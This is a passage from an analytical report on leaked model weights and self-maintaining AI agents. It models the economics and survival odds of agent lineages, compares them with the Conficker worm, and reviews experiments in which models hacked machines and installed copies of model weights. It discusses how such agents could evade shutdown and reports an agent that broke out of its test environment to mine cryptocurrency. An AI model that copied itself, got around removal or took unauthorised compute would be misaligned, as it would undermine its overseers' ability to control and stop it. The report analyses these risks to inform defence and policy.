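| Desktop Mac with 256 GB of memory | 21.6 | 23 seconds | 13 hours |

The cost of hardware is therefore a weak defence against a patient person with a stolen file but a much stronger one against a self-maintaining agent, at least while capable models are this large. Someone who needs a few pages of instructions can get them from a laptop in an evening. An agent that has to find new servers faster than people shut down its old ones could hardly manage at two tokens per second.

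Tse and colleagues expect the largest open-weight models to be misused mainly by people with plenty of resources, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. This seems right for fine-tuning, which generally needs more memory than running a model. But the experiments with GLM-5.2 suggest that the barrier to running a model is already lower than the price of five accelerators implies. It will probably fall further as hardware improves, and a file stored today will still be usable then.

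### Whether the hazard fades

Even if a leaked model can't be deleted, it may become unimportant once other people publish models that are just as good. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If so, someone who steals a leading model gets a head start of only a few months over people who wait for a comparable open-weight one.

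Epoch AI based this figure on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months. This method favors open models because it counts them as having caught up if they could plausibly be as good. When Epoch AI required them to score strictly higher, the average gap grew to six months.

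The true gap may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it about eight months. Companies also don't always release their best models, so a thief could take one that had never appeared in any index. But *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, although the best closed model at the time was further ahead.

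Even an eight-month gap is short compared with the lifetime of a file, so the advantage from a leaked model fades quickly for general abilities such as writing and programming. Hardly anyone would now want to steal LLaMA, for example.

Its absolute abilities don't fade, however. A model that can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus will still be able to do so in ten years, however many better models there are, because the steps that work today will probably still work. Only changes in the outside world could make it less useful, such as DNA companies screening orders more carefully or governments stockpiling vaccines. Some harms are easier to defend against. A model that knows about a particular flaw in a web browser becomes less useful once everyone has installed the fix, although it may still be able to find new flaws.

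### Marginal risk and the first model past a threshold

The usual way to compare these considerations is by marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The concept applies to leaks too. A leaked file adds little risk if a criminal could get equally good help from a free model or a textbook.

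Suppose a terrorist group has a 1% chance of making a weapon with textbooks and the open models that exist today, and a 5% chance with a newly leaked model. The marginal risk from the leak is then four percentage points. If somebody publishes an equally capable model four months later, the group will have a 5% chance even without the leaked file, and the marginal risk of the leak will fall to zero. But the group will still have a 5% chance of making the weapon, so marginal risk is a poor measure of how much danger people are in, even though it is a good measure of how much difference one leak makes.

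It can also be misleading when there are many releases in a row. If ten new open-weight models each raise the group's chance by half a percentage point, each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to the last one, even though the ten together raise the chance by five points.

CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a report by a European think tank, describes a case in which two companies made different choices about releasing weights. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That July, DeepSeek's R1 model, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. CFG accepts that these benchmarks don't match Anthropic's tests for weapons risk, so R1 may have been better overall but worse at helping people make these weapons. A leak of Opus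 4 could therefore still have added to the risk. Epoch AI's four-month figure has a similar limitation, because it is an average over many skills and the gap in virology could be much longer or shorter.

People who worry about permanence can accept most of this and still object that the argument from marginal risk fails for the first model past a dangerous threshold. No other available model can do what that model does, so its leak is responsible for the whole increase in risk. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to open-weight models near the frontier for a similar reason, since these releases have the most consequential risks and benefits.

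How long the first leak matters depends on what other developers would have done. If one of them would have published a similar model four months later anyway, the leak only brings the danger forward by four months. Losing that time could still be serious if defenders needed it to fix software or prepare vaccines, but the file's permanence would add no harm after that. If governments and companies would have kept all such models private, the leak undoes their decision for as long as the file survives. Epoch AI's estimate can't show which would happen, because it comes from a period when several companies were willing to publish nearly everything they made.

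*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that official bodies in Britain and the United States recognise restricting the publication of frontier weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear procedure for deciding when to do so. A leak would remove the option of restricting publication.

A model may also be the first to pass a threshold without any warning. CFG points out that, without better testing, people may discover a dangerous ability only after the model is out and somebody has misused it. The developer of a hosted model can then add safeguards or switch the model off. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to set stricter limits for models whose weights they plan to publish than for models they will host. The same reasoning supports closely guarding the weights of a new private model before testing is complete.

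## What a running agent needs to keep itself going

Unlike a stored copy of a model, which needs no upkeep, a running agent needs a working computer, a way to pay for it, and a replacement whenever somebody shuts it down.

Qu and colleagues call an agent that can meet these needs "self-sovereign". In practice, the term means the same as "self-maintaining", but they define it more precisely, by four properties.

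### Four properties of a self-sovereign agent

Suppose somebody sets up an agent to translate product manuals for small firms. It has what Qu and colleagues call operational independence if it can find customers, translate their manuals and deliver the work with nobody watching. It has resource autonomy if it also collects payments and spends them on inference and servers, so that it needs no fixed sponsor. Persistence means it can move, copy or restart itself on other machines. Adaptive capability means it can change its methods when conditions change, for example by switching to subtitles when demand for manuals disappears.

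For an agent to count as persistent, Qu and colleagues require only that shutdown by any single party be "practically difficult", which is a lower standard than warnings about unstoppable agents might suggest. If stopping the translation agent takes three cloud companies and a payment firm acting together, the agent is persistent in their sense, even though people can still stop it.

An agent doesn't have to disobey anyone to meet the definition of self-sovereign. Qu and colleagues mainly consider agents that never rewrite the overall goal their developer chose, such as earning money. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball calls the agents that broke into Hugging Face rogue but not sovereign, because they made no attempt to copy their weights or find replacement compute. An agent could also be sovereign without being rogue. Ball has met people, some of them wealthy, who told him they intend to release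 self-sovereign agents. These agents would do what their makers wanted, at least at first, and better security at AI companies would not prevent their release.

### What would still stop an agent at each level

Qu and colleagues arrange the properties into four levels. At level 1, the developer of the translation agent pays for everything and can switch it off. Most current agents are at this level, including those that work for long periods without supervision, because they still depend on the person paying for the server.

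At level 2, the agent controls its own money and earns enough to cover its costs, so it would keep running even if its developer lost interest or died. Qu and colleagues think a cryptocurrency wallet would suit such an agent, because whoever has the key controls the funds and no bank can close the account. But the company that hosts the agent can still shut it down, and its savings are useless if no running program can spend them.

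A running agent also needs sellers who will take its money. Cryptocurrency lets people open accounts and transfer funds without identifying themselves, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of how the two technologies interact. But they also write that cryptocurrency is little used for payment and that its integration with AI is at a very early stage. They list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers that this integration might create, and say that researchers still need to find out which of these dangers are realistic.

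At level 3, the agent can set up working copies of itself on other servers without help. Qu and colleagues call the resulting family of copies a lineage. No single host can end it, but companies might shut copies down faster than the remaining copies can replace them. The copies may also share a weakness. If they all find customers through the same freelance website and it bans automated translators, the whole lineage loses its income at once, no matter how many servers it has.

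Most existing experiments with self-maintaining agents have only one source of income, according to Qu and colleagues, so a change in a platform's rules could easily put them out of business. That source is typically issuing "meme coins" (cryptocurrencies based on internet jokes). These experiments include Truth Terminal, a chatbot that manages a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun, a project in which agents reproduce and compete.

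An agent at level 4 also revises its own tools and strategies. It monitors its profits, failures and bans, proposes a change, tests it, adopts it, and reverses it if the results get worse. After losing access to the freelance website, the translation agent might look for customers by email. No single company has an obvious way to stop such an agent. But it still needs chips, electricity and income, and a coordinated effort could cut off enough of these to shut it down.

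A level 4 agent could also break itself. Qu and colleagues note that an agent's attempts to improve itself can damage skills it already had, and that small errors tend to build up over long tasks. If the copies share a faulty update before the fault is detected, they may all fail together. An agent could reduce this risk by keeping some copies on the old version, though it would then adapt more slowly.

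### The break-even condition

To reach level 2, an agent must satisfy a simple condition:

expected revenue ≥ operating cost

The condition compares an agent's income and costs over the same period, such as a week. Qu and colleagues argue that agents may soon meet it, citing two figures. The AI company MiniMax reports that an agent using its M2.5 model can cost about $1 an hour to run under certain configurations, which comes to $168 for a week of continuous operation. A developer reported that his agent had written and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in one week. If both figures applied to the same agent, it would have a surplus of about $32 for the week.

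The cost and income figures are for different agents, and nobody has shown that an agent with MiniMax's costs could earn the blogging agent's income. MiniMax's figure might also leave out expenses that an independent agent would have, such as a rented server, transaction fees and failed attempts. An extra $5 a day in expenses would turn the surplus into a loss. The $200 comes from a LinkedIn post by the blogging agent's developer, and people are more likely to post about a good week than a bad one. The blog posts earned about ten cents each, and a second agent publishing another 2,000 might earn less because it would be competing for the same readers.

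One week is also too short to judge whether an agent can cover its costs. An agent that earns $200 in its first week and nothing in the next three has covered less than a third of its costs for the month. Agents have also struggled with a wider range of paid work. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects, on which one of the best agents completed only 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. This figure is probably out of date, because models have improved a great deal since then. The benchmark also measured success at tasks, not profit, and Qu and colleagues don't know of a good one that measures both income and costs.

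One reply to sceptics is that an agent doesn't have to be profitable all the time or at every kind of work. It could specialise in one profitable niche, or run only when there are customers. This makes the profitability condition easier to meet. But an agent that switches itself off for a month needs something to switch it on again, and if its host deletes the files in the meantime, it has no chance to respond.

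The condition also concerns only averages, so an agent can meet it and still run out of money. An agent that only just breaks even on average eventually will, because a long enough run of bad weeks will exhaust any fixed reserve. To last, it needs a surplus in most weeks or someone to bail it out.

Ball distinguishes language models from other software by their running costs. In Hyperdimensional, he calls these costs the only limit on self-replication that is intrinsic to AI, and he expects that people will have to create most of the other limits through laws and institutions.

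Ball also doubts that honest work would pay well. If an agent that cost $168 a week to run could earn its owner $1,000 from translation, many other people would run agents too, and the price of translations would fall until the agents barely covered their costs. He calls this "subsistence" labour. Cheaper inference might not help an independent agent much, because its competitors' costs would fall as well.

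An agent that earned just enough to cover its running costs could keep itself going, but it could not multiply. Suppose a new copy needs a week's running costs, $168, as its starting reserve. An agent with a surplus of $32 a week would take just over five weeks to save this, so it could make about 0.027 new copies a day. To make 0.10 copies a day, it would need to earn about $286 a week. An agent's finances therefore limit how many losses its lineage can withstand.

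Ball expects many agents to turn to crime because it sometimes pays better, and Qu and colleagues worry that an agent meant for honest work might drift into fraud for the same reason. Fraud would raise the agent's income but also give victims, banks and the police a reason to look for it. An agent that stole computing power by spreading to hijacked computers, as worms have done for decades, would almost entirely avoid the need to break even, because the computers' owners would pay for the electricity.

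### Replication against removal

For a lineage to persist at level 3, Qu and colleagues give a second condition:

replication rate > removal rate

The replication rate is how many new working copies each running copy makes per day, and the removal rate is the share of running copies that people shut down per day. A birth-death model, which biologists use to study small populations, shows what follows from this condition. In the simplest version, every copy has the same two constant rates, and what happens to one copy doesn't affect the others. The rates used here are illustrative, not estimates for real agents.

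Suppose that each copy makes 0.10 new copies a day and has an 8% chance of being removed each day. The number of copies then grows on average by about 2% a day and doubles in about 35 days. Even so, a line that starts with a single copy will probably die out, because somebody may shut that copy down before it makes another.

To find the probability, call it *q*, consider the next thing that happens to the copy. Out of every 18 such events, 8 are removals and 10 are replications, in line with the two rates. If it is a removal, the line has ended. If it is a replication, there are now two copies, and the line ends only if both of their lines end, which has probability *q* × *q*. So

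*q* = 8/18 + (10/18) × *q*²

This equation has two solutions, 0.8 and 1. The correct one is 0.8, because the probability that the line has ended starts at zero and rises towards the smaller solution without passing it. In general, when replication is faster than removal, the probability that the line eventually ends is the removal rate divided by the replication rate.

If there are several copies at the start, the probability that all of their lines end is 0.8 raised to the power of the number of copies.

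| Copies at the start | Probability that all lines die out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.01 |

In this model, defenders who find one escaped agent have a good chance of stopping the outbreak, even with methods too slow to contain a larger one. Once there are 20 copies, the same methods will almost certainly fail.

If the removal rate rises to 12% while the replication rate stays the same, the lineage is certain to die out eventually, but it may take a long time. The expected number of copies shrinks by about 2% a day, so 1,000 copies fall below one after about 345 days (the natural logarithm of 1,000, divided by 0.02). Even then, there is about a 15% chance that at least one copy is still running. Over the whole decline, the 1,000 copies and their descendants would run for a combined total of about 50,000 days, or 137 years, so they could do a lot of damage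 before dying out.

Qu and colleagues argue that control by cloud companies and governments affects the "prevalence, not existence" of self-sovereign agents. In the model, however, reducing prevalence can also end a lineage. Controls that keep it down to a few copies make it much more likely to die out by chance, and controls that remove copies faster than they replicate will end it. Qu and colleagues would be right if people kept releasing new agents, because ending one lineage does not prevent the next, but the agents would then depend on people to persist.

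### Where the simple model goes wrong

A single action can remove many copies. Suppose that nobody removes copies one by one, but every 40 days the cloud companies share information and together shut down 99% of the copies. The number of copies would shrink, even though the average removal rate, about 2.5% a day, is only a quarter of the replication rate. In the first 40 days, 1,000 copies would grow to about 55,000, and the companies would cut them to about 550. After the next sweep, about 300 would remain. Copies would have to multiply a hundredfold between sweeps to recover, but in 40 days they multiply only about 55-fold.

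If a single action can affect every copy, the lineage may end however fast it has been growing. Copies that all buy inference from one company or share a wallet are at risk of this. Ball expects groups of agents to spread across dozens of cloud providers, which would make it harder to act against every copy at once. It would also make the agents more complicated to run and give dozens of companies a chance to notice them.

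Uneven removal can also help the agents. Suppose that most of 1,000 copies face a removal rate of 12%, but 20 are on servers whose owner ignores complaints, where the rate is 2%. The larger group shrinks while the 20 double about every nine days, so the total would fall for weeks before it started to rise. Defenders therefore need to know how quickly they can remove copies from the worst hosts, which an average removal rate doesn't show.

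Another unrealistic assumption is that the next copy can always find a free computer. Owners of accelerators tend to notice when somebody uses them without paying, and the number of customers is limited too. If the simple model with 8% removal is capped at ten copies at once, a line starting from one copy lasts 77 days on average. With a cap of 100 copies, the average is about seven million years, although most lines still end early.

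Seven million years is absurd as a forecast, since it assumes that neither side learns anything in that time. But the comparison shows that limiting agents' compute is very effective when the limit is tight and nearly useless when it is loose. Whether a limit is tight depends on the size of the model, so a shortage of accelerators would restrict copies of GLM-5.2 but not the much smaller models that Zhou and Freeman imagine running on television boxes.

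The rates would also change as both sides adapted. Agents might move to hosts that are slow to respond, or find better-paid work and so replicate faster. Defenders might learn to recognise the agents' habits. Qu and colleagues suggest that companies monitor unusual automated purchases of servers, charge fully automated customers more, and require proof that the customer is human in sensitive areas. An agent at level 4 would look for ways around these measures, and might hire people to help. Finding out which side would adapt faster requires evidence that a model with constant rates can't provide.

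### The Conficker worm

Computer worms give some idea of how such contests go over many years. A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without their users' help. Conficker, which researchers first detected in November 2008, spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had only just fixed. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, report that about a third of computers still lacked the fix in January 2009.

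That month, the security company F-Secure estimated that infections had grown from 2.4 million to over nine million in four days, doubling about every two days, according to IT Pro's *Windows worm could create the ‘world’s biggest botnet’*. An AI agent that has to rent its servers could not easily match that growth, because Conficker was a small program that ran on its victims' computers.

The worm's authors controlled it through websites. Each day, infected computers tried to contact 250 new web addresses, and the authors had to register only one to send instructions. Microsoft, the organisations that manage internet addresses, and others formed a working group to register or block all 250 first. A member of the group wrote in SecurityWeek that this was almost manageable by hand. Then the authors released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, spread over more than a hundred national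 and other domains.

The group mostly kept up. Conficker's authors lost control of most of their network and, according to Asghari and colleagues, later abandoned it. Without them, Conficker could no longer adapt, but the copies kept spreading. In December 2009, *Conficker may be forgotten, but it's not gone* (DiMino, 2009) announced new statistics from the Shadowserver Foundation, which tracks malicious software, and put the network at 6.5 million computers.

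In most countries infections peaked around the end of 2010, probably because the worm was running out of vulnerable computers. They then fell by a nearly constant percentage each year, which Asghari and colleagues estimate at 37% in the median country. They found no sign that national programmes for cleaning up infected computers had sped up the decline, possibly because internet providers saw little reason to deal with a worm that its creators could no longer use.

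Conficker was failing the survival condition because people were removing copies faster than it made new ones. But nearly a million computers were still infected in 2014, almost six years after it appeared. At a decline of 37% a year, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall below one.

The actual decline may have been even slower. At the same pace, infections would have fallen to about 100,000 by mid-2019. Yet *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) gives an estimate of up to 500,000, compared with more than 10 million at the outbreak's peak. The figures are not strictly comparable. Researchers usually count internet addresses, and Asghari and colleagues warn that such counts can be wrong by a factor of ten within days, because one computer may use many addresses. Still, a slowdown would make sense if people had first cleaned the computers that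 were easiest to clean.

Some of the remaining infections are very hard to remove. Carhart and Hoff (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT*, report that Conficker was still spreading through industrial networks in July 2026, though they don't estimate the total number of infections. A refinery may have run the same control system since 2003, and replacing it could cost millions. Installing the fix might require the manufacturer's approval and a shutdown possible only once or twice a year. Even after a successful clean-up, a contractor may bring the worm back by plugging in an old device.

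Isolation can also protect a worm from its off switch. Carhart and Hoff give the example of WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files around the world in 2017. A researcher registered a web address that its copies were checking for, and the copies that could reach it stopped encrypting. Copies on some industrial networks with no internet connection can't reach the address and are still spreading. An AI agent would gain less from isolation, because a copy without a connection couldn't earn money or buy inference. It would need its weights stored locally and a machine able to run them.

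Conficker has no goals and doesn't understand the people trying to remove it. The people who wrote it made the clever decisions, and it has survived for many years since they stopped working on it. Long survival is therefore poor evidence that a program is intelligent or wants to survive. It may only mean that nobody thinks removing the last copies is worth the effort.

Conficker's survival has not been a catastrophe either. It does not destroy or steal data, according to CyberScoop (2017). In April 2009 its creators used it to install a fake antivirus program, and close to a million people paid between $50 and $100 for it. Bekker describes this as the only use anyone ever made of the network. Carhart and Hoff are more concerned. They have seen old worms crash ageing computers and disrupt industrial operations, and they quote the head of their company, Dragos, as saying that Conficker has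 done more damage to industrial organisations than China, Russia and Iran combined. Dragos sells security services to those organisations, so it has an interest in persuading them that the problem is serious. Still, the disruption it describes is real harm, though well short of disaster.

Conficker might have done much more harm if its creators had kept control, since they could have installed any program on millions of computers. The working group prevented this by cutting the worm off from the people who gave it orders, without removing the worm itself. That method would not work against a self-maintaining agent, which makes its own decisions wherever it runs. Defenders would instead have to cut off its money or its compute, since an agent that runs on rented servers, unlike Conficker, needs both.

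## What experiments show about self-copying and survival

An experiment on self-copying can count success when the weights arrive on another machine, when a copy starts there and answers a request, or when the copy is still running after people have tried to remove it. Researchers have repeatedly measured the first two, and models have become much better at both. Researchers have hardly measured survival, although warnings about unstoppable agents depend on it most.

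### Early tests in 2024 and 2025

In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that two open-weight models could make working copies of themselves without human help. According to the blogger bernardogv in *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, the team's paper reported success rates of 50% for Meta's Llama 3.1-70B and 90% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-72B. Each model had only ten trials, so Llama's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

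The team said that the models had crossed a red line, which was a defensible claim under the Beijing statement because that statement limits abilities. But the result was weak evidence that a model could escape, because the researchers asked the agent to make the copy and gave it access to the computer where the copy would go.

In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench, which breaks self-replication into parts and tests them with 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's control, installing copies on new compute and staying there for long periods. The researchers tested five leading models and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded on many of the components and were improving rapidly.

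Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. This standard is generous because, if the attempts are independent, a model can meet it while succeeding less than 7% of the time on each one. That success rate may be enough for an agent that can safely try again, but not for one that would be detected when it fails.

In AISI's RepliBench test of seven models, the best performers were good at obtaining compute, such as by navigating a cloud company's website, but struggled to install copies on that compute and keep their access. AISI also warned that a model that passed every component task might still fail to combine them. Because RepliBench scores persistence as separate tasks, it cannot show how long a group of running copies would last.

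Both sets of results are now old. Fudan's Xudong Pan and colleagues later tested 32 models, and 11 copied themselves, according to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). AISI's measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The newer experiments also test the whole sequence at once.

### Palisade Research's complete copies

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could break into a second machine it had no access to and start a working copy there. This is the Palisade Research experiment behind Jeffrey Ladish's warning in the Guardian. Most runs took place on a server divided into sealed compartments that behave like separate computers. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

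Excluding runs in which the model refused the task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs (81%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36 (33%). Opus 4.6 refused four times and GPT-5.4 refused 46 times. With those refusals counted as failures, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 72% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 15%. Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but the lower figures are better evidence of what a user who simply asked would get.

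The researchers gave Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the weights of an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, to install, because the two models' own weights stay on their developers' servers. Neither model therefore copied itself. When Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had to do the same task with its own weights, it succeeded in 9 of 47 runs (19%). Copies installed by Opus 4.6 would therefore be much worse than Opus 4.6 at making further copies. A smaller and newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs (33%).

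Air and colleagues also recorded how far each run got, which separates moving a file from starting a copy. The table leaves out refusals.

| Model | Runs | Weights reached the second machine | Working copy started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 32 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 27 | 16 |

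Opus 4.5 moved the weights in 86% of its runs but got a working copy in only 16%. It would have looked nearly as capable as Opus 4.6, released three months later, if the experiment had measured only whether the files were moved. Most of the improvement between the two models was in getting the copied model to run.

In some successful runs, the agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, though nobody had suggested this. A running agent can therefore use a published weight file to set up a new copy, even if it never transfers the weights from its own machine.

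Air and colleagues then tested whether copies could make further copies. They saved a machine on which Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had installed itself and started the next round from it. The copies succeeded in 10 of 114 runs in that round and 6 of 94 in the next. An agent with a single attempt at each round would complete all three about once in a thousand tries. The researchers could restart from a saved machine after every failure, whereas an agent on somebody else's network could try again only if its failure had gone unnoticed.

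In their most striking result, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in a chain across rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. After one prompt on the Canadian machine, it made three successive copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help. The last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment. They could stop it easily because they had rented every machine and knew where each copy was.

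### How far the Palisade results carry over

Air and colleagues acknowledge they made the targets easy. Each had a single simple flaw and none of the defensive layers a company would normally use, and the prompt told the agent which machine to enter. The researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding a poorly protected server with enough accelerator memory to run the agent's model.

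Moving the weights is also conspicuous. The larger Qwen model is about 119 gigabytes and would take more than two and a half hours to send at 100 megabits per second. Air and colleagues reply that transfers of this size are routine for organisations that work with AI models. That is true of an AI company, but both the transfer and the accelerators would be hard to explain at a dentist's office.

The researchers also compare the 30 to 60 minutes that each copy took with the ten days that organisations typically need to detect an intrusion. This comparison may overstate the agents' advantage, because the copying time covers only a successful copy onto a machine that the researchers had provided, not the search for the next machine or the failed attempts. The ten days are for intrusions of all kinds, many of which are probably harder to notice than an agent that fills a disk and occupies a server's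 accelerators.

The improvement over time is harder to dismiss because older and newer models faced the same weak targets. Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and GPT-5, released that August, never succeeded. Casanova-Mazet, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, considers this trend the new part of the study. The trend does not show how quickly models are improving against well-defended machines, where success rates may not start to rise until models are much more skilled.

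### A week on a test network

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer test than making three copies in an afternoon. The researchers tested whether an agent based on a small open-weight model could work out for itself how to spread between different kinds of machine. They ran it 15 times, for a week each time, on an isolated network of 33 machines, which included servers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices.

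After seven days, the agent had started copies on an average of 20.4 machines. Those copies had made further copies, reaching about five generations on average and seven at most. Few ordinary devices can run a language model, so the agent started a local copy of its model only on machines with a suitable accelerator. Copies on weaker machines sent their requests to one of those machines. The agent therefore spread mostly by copying its harness, and relied on a limited number of copies of the weights.

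The agent did not rely on a company for inference, so no company could have stopped it by closing an account. Guan and colleagues add that no single machine was essential. The machines with accelerators were still weak points, because copies on other machines depended on them for inference. Defenders who found and shut down those machines would have disabled many copies at once.

If the agent had spread at a steady pace, each copy would have made about 0.44 new ones a day, and defenders would have had to remove copies at the same rate to keep the number constant. That would be demanding on a real network, but the researchers had filled this one with known weaknesses. The results also show how many machines the agent reached, not how many it could have kept if people had tried to clean them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews the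 experiment, notes that isolating machines, cancelling passwords and installing fixes would still interrupt the spread.

### Anthropic's television boxes

Every successful agent so far needed at least one machine with a powerful accelerator. In October 2026 research for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman ran several separate tests of whether agents could manage without one, and the results are easy to confuse.

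One test covered only hardware, and the model in it did not copy anything. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the researchers connected 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each and ran a 26-billion-parameter model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, across them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, a 500-token page takes about 21 minutes and a million tokens take about a month.

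Another test was about installation. A 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, managed to set up an inference server on eight of nine types of hardware, ranging from small developer boards to Macs and data-centre chips. Agents also improved when they inherited notes from earlier attempts. Success rates rose from 45% in the first generation to as high as 84% later, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*. The weights stayed the same, and only the notes changed. (*Self-replication* can also mean something closer to biology, as in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), where programs alter a model's weights as they copy them.)

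The test that produced most of the headlines used eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. The researchers left the devices open, so getting in took no skill, and tested whether an agent could spread from one device to all the others. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

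GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device rather than copying itself. The test therefore measured how well a large model could install working copies of a small one. Zhou and Freeman warn that a future replicator would have no central point to shut off, but the system they tested had one, the GLM-5.2 server. Turning it off would have left eight devices running a model that could not continue installing copies.

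Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech who has studied worms since the early 2000s, makes a related criticism in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*. He says the experiment is "not full propagation" because a worm normally puts a complete copy of itself on each machine. He expects a real AI botnet to install a small program on most devices that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. Guan and colleagues' agent worked in much the same way.

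### The gap between capable models and small ones

So far, the only models that can reliably do the whole job are too large for cheap devices. Even at 4 bits per parameter, GLM-5.2 would fill the memory of 93 television boxes with four gigabytes each, leaving none for the boxes' own software. The boxes would also have to exchange data constantly, which would slow the model down and create a lot of network traffic.

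Small models can do most of the individual steps, but errors add up. According to iXBT's *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), Zhou and Freeman divide the self-copying cycle into four stages: finding a device, getting in, setting up the model and moving on. A model that gets through each stage 80% of the time completes all four only 41% of the time. It could still spread if it had time for several attempts, so reliability matters most when each attempt is slow.

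Zhou and Freeman predict that a model with about 30 billion parameters could reach the necessary level by the end of 2026. According to the Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, this depends on small models continuing to improve at their historical rate. The researchers measured that rate with Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. A small model could match GLM-5.2 on the index and still be worse at long tasks on unfamiliar machines. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have guessed the summer of 2027. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Geo News that nobody yet knows how likely models are to spread by themselves.

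A small model would still be slow, even if it were capable enough. At the speed of the television boxes, setting up inference on a new device would take Qwen3.5-9B between 28 and 51 hours and Gemma4-26B-A4B between 71 and 150 hours, while a conventional worm needs seconds. An AI agent might make up for this by handling devices its creators had never seen, or by using ordinary code for routine steps and the model only when something unexpected happens.

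Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take a single agent about 6,300 years, but agents would work in parallel, so this figure overstates how long the infection would take. If every device could run its own agent and nobody removed any, the number of agents would pass two million after 21 doublings, or about 25 days at 28 hours per doubling. Real growth would be slower, since even a 9-billion-parameter model at 4 bits is too large for a device with four gigabytes of memory.

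Zhou and Freeman estimate that two million boxes could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B-A4B, but with a combined output of only about 40 H100 accelerators. One well-equipped server room could produce as much. The agents would gain more by breaking into such a room, which Zhou and Freeman also consider possible, but cheap devices would be little help in getting past its defences.

### Earning money

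Agents that rent their computers need income, and there is much less evidence that they can earn it than that they can copy themselves. The hardware costs in the Palisade study indicate roughly how much they would need. Qwen3.6-27B runs on one accelerator that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $168 to $336 a week. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needs two faster accelerators, which together cost $840 to $1,344 a week. The blogging agent that reportedly earned $200 in a good week could have paid only for the smaller model, and only at the low end of its price range.

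Neither of the main kinds of test shows whether an agent could cover such costs. RepliBench checked whether models could obtain compute, but not whether they could keep paying for it from their own earnings. The Remote Labor Index tests only the quality of freelance work. Freelancers also have to find customers, persuade them to pay and deal with complaints, and an agent that did excellent work could fail at any of these.

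Agents may also get money or compute without selling anything. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study in which researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. This shows that an agent can turn computing power into money, but this agent used computers that somebody else was paying for. An independent agent would have to mine enough to cover those costs, or keep finding computers whose owners did not notice. Zhou and Freeman, quoted in Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, raise the possibility of a model that "scams people for compute credits".

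### Behaviour under threat of shutdown

The copying experiments mostly measured ability, since the researchers told the models what to do. To test whether a model would copy itself on its own initiative, some researchers have told models that they are about to be replaced, retrained or shut down.

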